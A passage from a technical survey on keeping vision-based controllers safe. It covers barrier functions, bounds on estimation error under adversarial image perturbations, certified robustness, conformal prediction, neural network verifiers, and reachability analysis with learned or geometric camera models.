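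The framework's theorems give no guarantee for the machine that has to stay between −1 and 1. In that example, L_g h = −2x and L_g h₂ = −2, so the original barrier may need a large positive action while the second needs a large negative one. Lane keeping can run into the same conflict because a car also has to stay between two limits.

### Where δ comes from

All of these guarantees depend on an assumed bound on the estimation error. *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (Alan, Molnar and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the effect of assuming the wrong bound. It studies errors in the equations of motion rather than in the state estimate, but a similar trade-off applies. If the assumed bound is too small, the system is only guaranteed to stay within a set larger than the safe set, and if it is too large, the system is confined to a smaller set than necessary. In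 the paper's simulation of a pendulum balancing against an unknown force, the pendulum left its safe set when the controller assumed half the true bound. When the controller assumed twice the true bound, the pendulum stayed safe but used only part of the permitted range.

For an estimator that reads images, δ usually comes from data. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, bound the error at states close to the training data. If x_d is a training state at which the estimator's error is e_d, then the error at a nearby state x is at most

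e_d + S‖x − x_d‖,

where S limits how quickly the error changes as the state moves away from x_d. With e_d = 0.1 metres and S = 0.2, for example, the error half a metre away is at most 0.2 metres. To estimate S, they take additional samples around each training state and use the steepest change they find. If the samples are dense and the error varies smoothly enough, adding a calculable allowance turns this into a true upper bound.

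The bound is useful only while the machine stays near the training data, so the controller is also designed to keep it there. To do this, the controller needs accurate estimates, which are themselves assured only near that data. For systems with known linear dynamics, the paper gives conditions under which the estimator remains accurate and the controller keeps the machine near the data.

In the 2020 work on measurement-robust barriers, Dean and colleagues add a rule for where to collect the data. In their model, the error at a state is at most

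A r + B/√N,

where N is the number of training states within a distance r, and A and B depend on the learning method and the noise in the labels. With A r = 0.05 and B = 0.5, 25 nearby examples give a bound of 0.15, and 100 give 0.10. A designer should therefore collect more images at states where the barrier tolerates less error. Dean and colleagues call this a simplified model and point out that machine learning theory usually studies average error, whereas a safety proof needs a bound at every state.

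Neither bound covers an attack on the images. Both assume that the image is a fixed function of the state, y = p(x), so that a machine near a training state receives an image like the one in the training data. An attacker can change the image without moving the machine. At a training state, ‖x − x_d‖ = 0 and the 2019 bound is e_d, but an attacker who changed every pixel by 0.021 could add another 5.4 metres to the error of the example estimator with 128 pixel weights.

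The 2019 paper describes its noise model as adversarial, meaning that the controller tolerates any sequence of errors within the bound. The bound does not necessarily include errors caused by altered images. According to the paper, many of its results also extend to image noise if the estimator's response to that noise is bounded. For an attack, such a bound would have to cover every image the attacker could produce, and testing on clean images cannot establish it.

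Suppose a designer measures δ = 0.5 metres on clean images of the wall, but an attacker can make the estimate 2 metres too high. When the machine reaches the wall, the estimated distance is still 2 metres, so the measurement-robust filter allows a speed of up to 1.5 m/s. The machine hits the wall at its full speed of 1 m/s, just as it would with the standard filter.

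## Bounding the perception error under attack

The measurement-robust filter let the machine hit the wall because the designer had measured δ on clean images. Against an attacker, δ has to cover the error in the estimate from every image the attacker could send. Certified robustness can supply such a bound, because it limits how far the estimator's output can move when each pixel changes by at most ε.

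### From a pixel bound to a safe action

GUARDIAN, the safety filter by Rober and colleagues, computes this bound while the machine is running. The attacker replaces the clean image y with ỹ = y + Δ. The filter receives only ỹ, but the clean image must lie within ε of it, since no pixel has changed by more than that. The rest of the calculation follows from this:

1. The filter considers all images within ε of ỹ. The clean image is one of them.
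2. Bound propagation computes lower and upper limits on the estimator's output over all these images. The clean estimate q(y) lies between the limits.
3. The filter widens this range on both sides by e, the largest error the estimator makes on clean images. The result is a set X that contains the true state.
4. The filter looks for an action that is safe for every state in X.

Suppose the machine at the wall receives an image that gives an estimate of 1.5 metres, and the estimates for all images within ε of it range from 0.9 to 1.9 metres. With a clean error of up to 0.1 metres, the true distance is between 0.8 and 2 metres. The condition u ≥ −x then limits the approach speed to 0.8 m/s, whereas the standard filter would have allowed 1.5 m/s.

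The range changes with every image, so the filter has to be more cautious only where the estimator is easier to fool. A designer could also use the range in a measurement-robust barrier. In this example, δ would be 0.7 metres, the distance from the estimate to the farther end of the range.

The verifier does not produce the pixel bound ε, which is an assumption about the attacker, or e, which comes from a calibration after training. Bound propagation cannot check e, because that would require a formula for the camera. On test images, 0.3 percent of the errors exceeded the bound that Lin and colleagues used for the taxiing estimator. With such a bound, X can occasionally fail to contain the true state even without an attack.

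### How GUARDIAN chooses an action

GUARDIAN does not use a neural barrier. It relies on the Hamilton–Jacobi value function V, which is at least zero throughout the largest safe set. At each step, the filter computes

m(X, u) = min over x in X and over d of V(f(x, u, d)),

where d is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and f gives the next state. If m(X, u) is at least zero for the proposed action u, the filter lets it through. Otherwise it picks the action that makes m(X, u) as large as possible.

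Sometimes m(X, u) is negative even for the best action, so no action is provably safe for the whole set. A filter that needs a single action that is safe for every compatible state would fail here. Rober and colleagues prove that GUARDIAN still keeps the machine in the largest safe set if the machine starts there and two assumptions hold.

The proof relies on the machine having been safe so far, which means the true state has V(x) ≥ 0, even if some other states in X do not. At least one action is therefore safe for the true state. Suppose that steering further right never lowers V at the next step, for any state in X near the edge of the safe set. The filter then commands full right rudder. For the true state, this gives a V at least as high as the safe action would, so it is also safe, even though the true state is unknown.

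The two assumptions are:

- **A common safe direction.** Near the edge of the safe set, V has to be smooth, and within any convex region there, the same direction of control has to be safe at every state and under every disturbance. An engineer can check this before deployment.
- **Limited uncertainty.** Whenever the filter intervenes, every state in X must be either near the edge or so far inside that no single action can take the machine out. The states that are not that far inside must also fit into one convex region near the edge. The filter has to check this at run time, because the size of X depends on the image.

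For the aircraft, the limit on uncertainty rules out a set that reaches both edges of the runway, because the aircraft needs right rudder at one edge and left rudder at the other. The earlier example estimator with 128 pixel weights could produce such a set at ε = 0.04, where its range of possible offsets is more than 20 metres wide, the runway's full width. The theorem gives no guarantee then, so a designer would have to add a fallback, such as braking to a stop.

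The theorem also covers only one control input, such as a rudder angle, although Rober and colleagues think the method may work in practice with several.

A neural barrier could probably replace the value function V. The proof requires every state in the safe set to have an action that keeps the machine in that set, and a control barrier function verified for the same stepwise dynamics and disturbances would guarantee this. The designer would still have to check the common safe direction, and the filter would have to minimise a neural network's output over X. Rober and colleagues leave learned value functions to future work.

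### Tests on the runway and among landmarks

In the taxiing test, GUARDIAN took 0.032 seconds per step on an ordinary desktop processor, about a third of the time between two images. For about six images, between 233 and 236 metres along the runway, X extended outside the safe set. The filter responded with full right rudder, and the aircraft stayed on the runway.

To check the theorem, Rober and colleagues simulated 100,000 other paths that the aircraft could have taken, given the images it received. Each path started at a random state in the first set X and had random disturbances, and the simulation moved the aircraft back into X whenever it left. All the paths stayed safe, but they used the images and rudder commands from a single attacked run. So they test whether the filter protected every state the aircraft might have been in during that run, but provide little evidence about other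 attacks.

The second test used the vehicle that has no camera and locates itself by its distances to four landmarks. It has four state variables. The estimator received the last three sets of distances, and the attacker could change each distance by up to 5 centimetres. GUARDIAN kept the vehicle inside its 10 by 10 metre region in all 20 runs for each of two landmark arrangements. A standard Hamilton–Jacobi filter, which treats the estimate as correct, did not always keep the vehicle inside the region.

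One arrangement of landmarks was a square, and the other was a triangle with most of the landmarks along one diagonal. In the triangle, the distances gave redundant information about position along that diagonal and less about position across it, so the same 5 centimetres caused larger errors. GUARDIAN computed larger sets for the triangle and acted more cautiously.

Rober and colleagues also calculated the sensitivity to errors directly from the geometry and found a similar pattern. This suggests that the pattern is not just a result of loose bounds, which can make the sets from bound propagation too large. The same check is not possible for a camera, because there is no simple geometric formula to compare with.

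### The comparison with barrier filters

Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with the measurement-robust filter, the robust filter and the version that adjusts its margin during operation. The test system was a single number x that had to stay between −1 and 1. It involved no images and no neural network. A sensor reading y determined the estimate by the formula

x̂ = 4/(1 + e^(−4y)) − 3.

This curve is steep near −1 and almost flat near 1. Raising the reading by 0.1 moves the estimate by about 0.4 if x is −0.95, but by less than 0.02 if x is 0.95.

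The controller's target was first −0.95 and later 0.95. A constant sensor error made the system appear higher than it was, which is dangerous near the lower limit.

| Filter | Sensor error 0.1 | Sensor error 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | safe, with little caution near the upper limit | safe |
| Measurement-robust | safe, but more cautious than GUARDIAN | optimisation failed |
| Robust, fixed margin | safe, but equally cautious at both limits | guarantee only for a larger set |
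| Robust, adjusted margin | left the safe set at the lower limit | guarantee only for a larger set |

The robust filter with a fixed margin used a single maximum error everywhere, so part of GUARDIAN's advantage came from better information about the error. The measurement-robust filter used the same error bounds as GUARDIAN, so its extra conservatism came from the barrier condition.

The test probably favours GUARDIAN, because the sensor's sensitivity varied so much between the two limits. Rober and colleagues also acknowledge that none of the three barrier filters was designed specifically for adversarial attacks. The comparison illustrates well how the filters differ, but it's weak evidence about their performance with a real camera.

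### Smoothing the network's output

Bound propagation needs the network's full structure, and its bounds tend to get looser as networks get deeper. Randomized smoothing, which needs only the network's outputs, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and takes the most common label. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the share of copies with each label can't change much.

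Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, p_a the probability of the most common label and p_b that of the runner-up. The label then stays the same for every perturbation of size less than

r = (s/2) · (N⁻¹(p_a) − N⁻¹(p_b)),

where N is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With s = 0.25, p_a = 0.9 and p_b = 0.1, r is about 0.32. Size here means the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes.

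Median smoothing limits how far an attacker can shift the output of a network that predicts a number. It runs the network on many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation s added, and takes the median prediction. If the attacker's perturbation has a Euclidean norm of at most r, the median stays between the N(−r/s) and N(r/s) quantiles of the noisy predictions for the clean image, where N is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. When r = s, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

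*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) combines both kinds of smoothing with a steering controller. The network predicts the road's grip from a camera image, rather than the car's position, and the controller uses a range of possible grip values to choose its gains and the highest safe speed. An attacker who makes a snowy scene look sunny to the network can make the car drive too fast.

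A classifier mistake counts as safe if it makes the controller more cautious. Heavy rain may be misclassified as snow, but not as light rain or sunshine. The certificate therefore only has to rule out the dangerous labels, which can allow a larger r than a guarantee that the label never changes.

The table shows results of attacks meant to make the car go too fast. Instability is the study's measure of how badly the steering loop loses control, and it was zero without an attack. The last column uses the noise level that worked best for each dataset.

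| Images | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Instability, attacked | Instability, attacked and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator | 98.6% | 0% | 200.0 | 6.4 |
| RTK, real road surfaces | 94.2% | 80% | 37.5 | 19.0 |
| RobotCar, real weather | 95.6% | 69% | 61.5 | 6.8 |

Smoothing reduced the instability but did not remove it. The certificate applies only to perturbations within r and to images that the smoothed network already classifies safely, so it evidently did not cover every attacked image.

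The network that predicted grip as a number did better. Under attack its instability was 200 on all three datasets, and median smoothing reduced it to zero at every noise level with almost no loss of speed. But cars using this network drove at little more than half the speed of those using the classifier, and their lower speed may have made them easier to stabilise.

Yang and colleagues claim that their guarantee for predicted numbers holds for attacks of any size, because a larger r widens the range of grip values. A wide enough range makes the car stop. However, their theorem computes the range from the clean image, which a car under attack does not have. One can repair this by taking the percentiles from the received image and widening the range by the network's largest clean error, as GUARDIAN does with its estimates.

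The guarantee also differs from forward invariance. It limits how far the car's motion can deviate from the intended motion. It assumes that the controller knows the car's offset and heading, so it would not cover an attack on the lane detector.

Smoothing is less useful against an attacker who changes every pixel. Changing each of n input values by ε produces a perturbation with Euclidean norm ε√n. For the taxiing image, ε = 0.021 gives a norm of 0.24, so a certificate with r = 0.25 covers the change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the same certificate covers a uniform change of only about a sixth of a grey level.

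### Certifying a sequence of actions

Smoothing and bound propagation cover one image at a time. Wu and colleagues extend such bounds over several steps for a policy that chooses from a short list of actions, such as changing lanes or braking. The policy assigns a value to each action at the estimated state and picks the one with the highest value.

For each image, the method first bounds the estimated state under all perturbations up to ε, then bounds each action's value over that range of states. Suppose the value is between 6 and 8 for keeping the lane, between 5 and 7 for braking, and between 2 and 4 for moving left. The attacker can't make the car move left, because keeping the lane always has a higher value. But the bounds don't rule out braking, so the set of possible actions contains keeping the lane and braking.

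A simulator then carries out both actions and produces a new state and image for each. The method repeats the calculation at each new state, which creates a tree of possible futures. If the tree contains no unsafe state up to the chosen number of steps, no sequence of perturbations within ε can cause a violation in that time. The method tries increasing values of ε from a fixed list and returns the last one that passes. For example, if the list is 1, 2 and 3 grey levels and an unsafe state first appears at 3, the certified ε is 2.

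The result is sound if the action sets include every action the attacker can cause. If the sets are also exact, the certified ε is at most one step of the list below the true limit. Loose bounds add branches that no attacker could reach, so a safe policy may fail the test.

Even with only three actions, the tree can contain about 14 million sequences of 15 steps. In the highway tests, the method explored less than 5 percent of the tree for 5 steps and less than 0.001 percent for 15, because the attacker could usually change the action at only a few states and the search stopped as soon as it found an unsafe state.

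This method does not need a separate bound on the estimator's clean error because the simulator supplies the clean image for every state in the tree. But the certificate applies only to the given starting state and to images and traffic that behave as they do in the simulator. The tests were also fairly simple, since the car's own position was known and the policy used the estimated positions of only the two nearest vehicles.

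The hybrid training that gave Wu and colleagues the most consistent certificates combines two other methods. One of them, RADIAL, increases the gap between the lowest possible value of the right action and the highest possible values of the others. The other trains the estimator and the policy separately. Its penalty for the estimator is

‖q_low(y) − x‖² + ‖q_high(y) − x‖²,

where q_low and q_high are the bounds on the estimate. If another car is 5 metres away and the bounds are 3 and 7 metres, the penalty is 8. Tightening them to 4.5 and 5.5 metres reduces it to 0.5. The estimator thus becomes easier to verify as well as more accurate.

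Each method alone gave the best certificates in some scenarios and relatively poor ones in others. The hybrid applies the RADIAL update to the estimator and policy together, then updates the estimator again with the penalty above. But training the estimator and policy separately gave by far the most accurate state estimates.

### Statistical error bounds

Many designers estimate δ statistically instead, which also works for networks that are too large to verify. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and its uncertainty. The model is fitted to true and estimated states recorded in many situations. Given a new estimate, it returns an ellipsoid of states that should contain the true one with high probability.

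Unlike GUARDIAN, this method trains a neural barrier together with a neural controller that must tolerate every state in the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoids are too large for training to succeed, the method collects more samples. If training still fails, the method lists the estimates that caused the problem so the designer can improve the perception system for those estimates.

Like Dean and colleagues, Sun and colleagues rely on data recorded without an attack. Suppose that in this data, the true offset was always within 20 centimetres of the centreline when the estimated offset was zero. The model then returns a small ellipsoid around zero for that estimate. If an attacker makes an aircraft at 8 metres appear to be at zero, the model returns the same ellipsoid, which doesn't contain the aircraft's true position. An attacker can therefore choose an estimate for which the model is very confident.

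Conformal prediction makes fewer assumptions about the errors. Suppose a designer measures the estimator's error on 999 calibration images. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the errors are ranked by size. There is therefore at least a 90 percent chance that it is no larger than the 900th smallest calibration error.

This argument requires exchangeability, which means that the new image could just as well have been one of the calibration images. An attacked image violates this assumption because someone chose it to produce a large error. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) reviews evidence that standard attacks such as PGD work against conformal prediction. It also reviews several fixes based on smoothing or verification.

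*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini et al., 2024) uses bound propagation to restore the guarantee, in two versions. The run-time version bounds the network's output over all images within ε of the received one, then widens that range by the calibration error. The result is GUARDIAN's set X with a statistical bound in place of e. The calibration version computes the worst error an attacker could cause on each calibration image and ranks these errors. It needs no verification at run time but must be recalibrated whenever ε changes.

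They tested both versions on three simulated tasks in which a network predicted the total reward of moving agents from their starting situation, not from images. The predicted intervals were meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The table gives the actual coverage at ε = 0.04, with the average interval length in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary conformal prediction | Verified at run time | Verified at calibration |
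|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 74.5% (0.49) | 98.5% (0.86) | 96.6% (0.81) |
| Spread | 76.8% (0.61) | 99.1% (0.99) | 97.7% (1.05) |
| Push | 84.1% (0.65) | 96.1% (0.80) | 92.4% (0.80) |

The length of the ordinary intervals barely indicated the attack. In the Adversary task, their average length rose only from 0.48 to 0.49 as ε increased from 0.01 to 0.04, while coverage fell from 87 to 75 percent. The attack used a single gradient step, so a stronger one might have reduced coverage further. Both robust versions exceeded the target coverage by several percentage points in most cases, so their intervals were longer than necessary.

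A designer who keeps ordinary conformal prediction can still estimate how much an attack could reduce its coverage. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses additional held-out data to compute a range that contains the coverage under attack with high probability.

Even the robust versions are difficult to use in a closed loop. They still assume that the clean images are exchangeable with the calibration images, but an attacker who steers an aircraft towards the edge of the runway changes which clean images its camera would record. The errors that the guarantee allows may also occur one after another, as with the 95 percent region for visual-inertial odometry.

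### How far verifiers scale

Verifying an estimator is much harder than verifying a barrier because an image has so many more inputs than a state. The annual competition for neural network verifiers includes both kinds of problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe neural safety certificates with two to six inputs and up to about 4,000 parameters. The image networks are larger:

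| Network in the competition | Input values | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers for small images | 3,072 | about 70,000 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0.9 to 1.8 million |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 8,112 | not listed here |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

A frame from a full-HD colour camera has about 6.2 million values, 41 times as many as VGG-16 receives and almost 50,000 times as many as the taxiing estimator does.

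*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. But this figure includes many small networks, and a solved problem can be a counterexample instead of a proof. Some problems on VGG-16 change only a single pixel.

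Networks trained for certification give more informative results. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and a bound of 2 grey levels, one network classified 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 66.0 percent robust. The verifier reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds on another 6.6 percent. Even if all of those were robust, about 11 percent of the images would be correctly classified but vulnerable to attack. At 8 grey levels, a network of the same design classified only 57.2 percent correctly, with 35.5 percent proved robust. A better verifier can therefore close only part of the gap between accuracy and proven robustness, and closing the rest requires more robust networks.

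A safety filter has an easier task in one respect, because it doesn't need a definite answer for every image. Fast bound propagation always returns a range, and a loose range makes the filter more cautious. But the filter has much less time. Jeary and colleagues needed about 0.5 seconds per image for one network that takes 32 by 32 pixel images, and 7.2 seconds for a larger network. A simpler method took 0.2 seconds per image for their largest network. None of these is fast enough for ten images per second, and the perturbations were much smaller than in the taxiing test.

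The guarantee also depends on the verifier's code being correct. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once.

Verifying a controller over a compressed description of the image avoids having to handle its many pixels directly. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) did this for driving networks in less than a second per check. One of the networks no longer met its specifications when the image changes became stronger. A proof of this kind covers only the images that the compressed description can represent, which may not include every image an attacker could produce by changing pixels.

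Designers can also shrink the image before it reaches the estimator. If each pixel in the smaller image is the average of a block of original pixels, and the attacker changes every original pixel by at most ε, the average also changes by at most ε. A proof for an 8 by 16 pixel image then covers such attacks on the full-resolution image. The runway's centreline remains useful at that size, but a pedestrian 50 metres ahead of a car may take up less than one pixel.

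## Verifying the whole loop with a model of the camera

GUARDIAN bounds the estimation error for an image that has already arrived. A proof made before deployment has to cover images that no camera has recorded yet, so it needs a function from the state to the image. Let p̂(x, z) be such a camera model, where z lists whatever can differ between two images from the same state, such as the light. The closed loop is then

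x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(p̂(x_t, z_t))),

where π stands for everything between the image and the action. Every part of this formula is known, so a verifier can treat the camera, the network and the dynamics as one long function. It could check a neural barrier this way, for every permitted z. Most studies compute a reachable set instead, which doesn't require anyone to find h but usually covers only a limited time.

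### How a reachable set grows

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, verify a simulated car that must stop before it reaches an obstacle. The camera delivers 20 images per second. A network uses each image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and a controller uses that estimate and the car's true speed to set a braking command u between 0 and 1. The car decelerates at 2.53 + 5.40u metres per second squared.

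Suppose the car is 20 to 20.6 metres from the obstacle and travels at 10 to 10.3 m/s. The verifier bounds every pixel over all these states and all permitted z, then the estimated distance, and finally the braking command. If the command lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the next distance is between 19.49 and 20.1 metres and the next speed between 9.71 and 10.07 m/s.

The range of speeds has widened from 0.3 to 0.35 m/s in one step, and the next step starts from this larger box. Some of the growth is artificial, because the box contains combinations of distance and speed that no car from the first box could reach. After enough steps, the box may include a collision even if every car in the first box would stop in time. Verifiers therefore divide the starting states into small cells and handle each cell separately.

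### Generative networks

According to Akinwande and colleagues, Katz and colleagues replaced the taxiing aircraft's camera in 2022 with a learned model, a conditional generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator learns to produce an image for a given state while a second network learns to distinguish these images from real ones. The generator also receives random numbers, called latent variables, which account for differences between images from the same state.

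Their generator had two latent variables, each between −0.8 and 0.8. To make verification easier, they trained a smaller network with 232,000 parameters to imitate the generator. They then divided the starting states into a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each about 16 centimetres by 0.16 degrees, and applied standard verification tools to the combined network.

The latent variables are a weakness of this approach because they have no clear physical meaning. Nobody can tell whether a value of 0.8 stands for a cloudier sky, a fainter centreline or some mixture of the two. Too wide a permitted range makes the verifier check images that the camera would never produce, while too narrow a range leaves real images out of the proof.

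Cai and colleagues introduced the braking benchmark in 2025, with a generative network that produces small greyscale images. With their method, they could not determine whether the car was safe in 38 percent of the cells.

### One image for each state

Geng and colleagues remove the latent variables. Their deterministic world model is a network that maps each state to a single image, so the verifier only has to consider the images that the range of states can produce.

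The model is trained on two goals. The first is to reproduce the real image, with more weight on the pixels that affect the controller's action most. These pixels are found by covering small patches of the image one at a time and recording how much the action changes. The second goal is to make the controller choose the same action for the generated image as for the real one. In a task where a car has to drive up a hill, adding the second goal reduced the average difference between the real and modelled paths from 3.05 to 0.07 percent of the state range.

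In all four test systems, the deterministic model was more accurate than a generative network with latent variables, and the verifier's bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower with it. But some of this gain in precision comes from proving less, because a model with one image per state leaves out changes in light that the verifier would otherwise have to bound.

Even without latent variables, the camera model and the controller network caused about 67 to 78 percent of the artificial growth in the reachable sets. Geng and colleagues reduce this growth by choosing carefully how to split the cells that the verifier could not decide:

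- A cell may contain both states that meet the requirement and states that violate it. No single verdict is then correct, so the method cuts the cell near the predicted boundary between the two kinds of state.
- A cell may contain only one kind of state, but with bounds too loose to prove it. For each state variable, the method simulates the loop from the centres of the two halves it would create, and cuts along the variable that makes the controller's actions differ most.

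The second rule, which is action-guided, helps when a variable affects the images only later. In the cart-pole task, a cart has to keep a pole upright. The cart's speed does not appear in the current image and has little effect on whether the pole falls, but it changes where the cart appears in later images. With the action-guided rule, 34 percent of the cuts were on this variable, compared with 6 percent with a rule based only on the pole's predicted safety.

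The table shows how much of the starting set was still undecided at the time limit, which was 400 seconds for the two-variable systems and 800 for the others.

| Task | State variables | Requirement over 20 steps | Undecided, cutting every variable | Undecided, action-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 2 | reach the top | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Pendulum | 2 | swing close to upright | 20.4% | 4.3% |
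| Cart and pole | 4 | keep the pole within 12 degrees | 21.9% | 8.2% |
| Braking car | 4 | don't collide, stop within 3.5 m | 80.6% | 55.6% |

The verifier counts a cell as decided when it proves either that every state in it meets the requirement or that every state violates it, so a decided cell may not be safe. The first two requirements are about reaching a goal rather than avoiding danger. For the braking car, the most relevant task here, the method left more than half of a small starting set undecided, and the 20 steps cover only 2 seconds.

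### Sunlight as a variable

Akinwande and colleagues reintroduce variation, but express it in physical units. The state determines the geometry of the scene, and latent variables change the brightness and contrast of each colour or feature channel. In the colour version of the braking benchmark, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The paper describes lighting and weather as conditions such a model could cover, but this one doesn't vary the weather.

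The verifier lets the latent variable take a new value at every step, so the proof also covers cases where the sun jumps from the horizon to its highest point between two images. This makes the proof stricter than ordinary driving requires.

The starting states cover distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, divided into 10,000 cells. The method first simulates thousands of sample paths in each cell to look for a crash. In the cells where it finds none, it computes reachable sets forwards. Where that isn't enough to prove safety, it also works backwards from the collision to show that the forward set at some intermediate step cannot lead to a crash in the time left.

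| Camera model | Method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale generative network | earlier method (Cai) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale generative network | new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The backward step decided 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells in the greyscale version and 4,216 of the 4,677 in the colour version. Nearly all the undecided colour cells are ones the method had not yet reached, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

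The number of crashes doesn't necessarily mean the controller is bad. Even full braking slows the car by only 7.93 m/s each second, so at 30 m/s it needs about 57 metres to stop. By this calculation, a crash is unavoidable from about 32 percent of the starting set, which accounts for most of the cells with a crash.

The accuracy of the camera models is a bigger concern. Akinwande and colleagues compared the generated images with simulator images held out from training their own models. The colour model's typical pixel error was 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 30 grey levels, even when it received the correct height of the sun. The greyscale generative network's error was about 47 grey levels, though part of this may come from a difference between the datasets, since the network's original training images are not public. The only complete result in the table is for this less accurate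 camera model. The taxiing images are simpler, and a world model with 231,000 parameters reproduced them with a typical error of about 8 grey levels.

The colour result also uses a simpler distance estimator than the original benchmark. The original estimator uses attention, a network operation that is hard to bound. Its average error was 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for the simpler one, but the method could prove only 10 cells safe in 10 GPU-hours, compared with 120. For now, a designer who wants a proof may have to accept less accurate perception.

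### Sampling the starting states

Checking every cell takes too much computation when there are many state variables. Ma and colleagues therefore verify only a random sample of starting states, but check each one against every value of the latent variables. They call the result semi-probabilistic because it covers the worst-case generated images but holds only statistically across starting states.

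Suppose the verifier proves v of N randomly drawn starting states safe for K steps. With confidence 1 − κ, the probability that a new starting state from the same source is safe is then at least

v/N − √(ln(2/κ) / (2N)).

Ma and colleagues use N = 2,000, so the square root is about 0.036 at 99 percent confidence. If the verifier succeeds for 1,800 states, the guaranteed probability is 86.4 percent, and if it succeeds for all of them, 96.4 percent. The second figure is rather cautious, since the simpler argument for samples without failures, which also works for sampled barrier conditions, would give 99.8 percent.

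The training is also designed to make the controller easier to verify. The training penalty is large when the bounds on the vehicle's distance from the centreline widen quickly, and the training program keeps returning to the starting states with the highest penalties. Training begins with short sequences and gradually lengthens them.

The tests covered a taxiing aircraft, lane following in CARLA and a one-tenth-scale physical car. The published version by Ma and colleagues adds a simulated drone avoiding obstacles. In the first three settings, the trained controllers had higher guaranteed probabilities than three existing methods for safe control, and they drove about as well as before. The images were greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels.

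The guarantee assumes that, for every state and every real environment, some value of the latent variables makes the camera model produce an image within ε of the real one. The reachable set then includes all images within ε of the generated ones. Ma and colleagues justify the assumption by the amount of training data and the flexibility of the generator, which make it plausible but don't prove it. For the model car, they adapted the CARLA generator with only 400 labelled photographs, so the assumption seems least secure in the one physical test.

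An attacker can also undermine the statistical part. If the proof covers 96 percent of starting states, an attacker who can choose when to start the attack may wait until the system is in one of the states it doesn't cover.

### Moving the parts of a scene

A camera model can use geometry instead of a trained network. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) divide the scene into objects and describe how each one moves in the image when the state changes. For a robot arm with two links, the first link rotates about a fixed point, while the second rotates and also shifts with the end of the first.

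For each object, an existing tool called DeepG computes a lower and an upper bound on every pixel. Both bounds are linear functions of the movement. Suppose the edge of a dark bar approaches a white pixel. Let μ be the position of the edge in pixel widths, so that the bar covers none of the pixel when μ is negative and all of it when μ = 1. The brightness is 1 for μ below 0 and 1 − μ after that. For μ between −1 and 1, it satisfies

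0.5 − 0.5μ ≤ brightness ≤ 1 − 0.5μ.

If the bounds did not depend on μ, the best ones would be 0 and 1, and the verifier would have to let each pixel along the edge be black or white independently of its neighbours. The linear bounds keep these pixels connected because they all depend on the same μ. The method can therefore handle a moving object, whereas a pixel bound ε large enough to cover the same movement would allow almost any image along the edge.

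After computing bounds for each object, the method layers the objects into a full image, with nearer objects covering those behind them. It then passes the pixel bounds through the controller and the dynamics. Estornell and colleagues tested it on a pendulum, the cart and pole, and the two-link arm, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At the largest size, bounding the image took 4.3 seconds per step for the pendulum, 17.3 for the cart and 26.2 for the arm.

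The reachable sets were useful for several steps but widened over time, especially for the arm's second link. They were also looser for larger images. The cause is unclear because each image size had its own controller, and the controllers for larger images may have behaved less predictably.

Unlike the learned models, this one contains no error from training. If the transformations match the way the images are produced, the reachable set contains every possible state. Such a match is realistic for a simple simulator with flat coloured shapes. But the method needs a complete list of what can appear in an image, and a photograph of a road contains shadows, reflections and objects that nobody has listed in advance.

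### Bounding the estimation error instead

Some methods skip the image and assume that the estimator's error stays within fixed limits. Lin and colleagues do this in RoVer-CoRe, which writes the estimate as x̂ = x + e and searches for the worst sequence of errors e. The method uses the Hamilton–Jacobi recursion, but with a fixed controller:

V_{j+1}(x) = min( ℓ(x), min over e and d of V_j(f(x, k(x + e), d)) ).

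There is no longer a maximum over actions because the controller is fixed, and both the error e and the disturbance d take their worst-case values. The machine stays safe if it starts in any state where V is still positive at the end of the computation.

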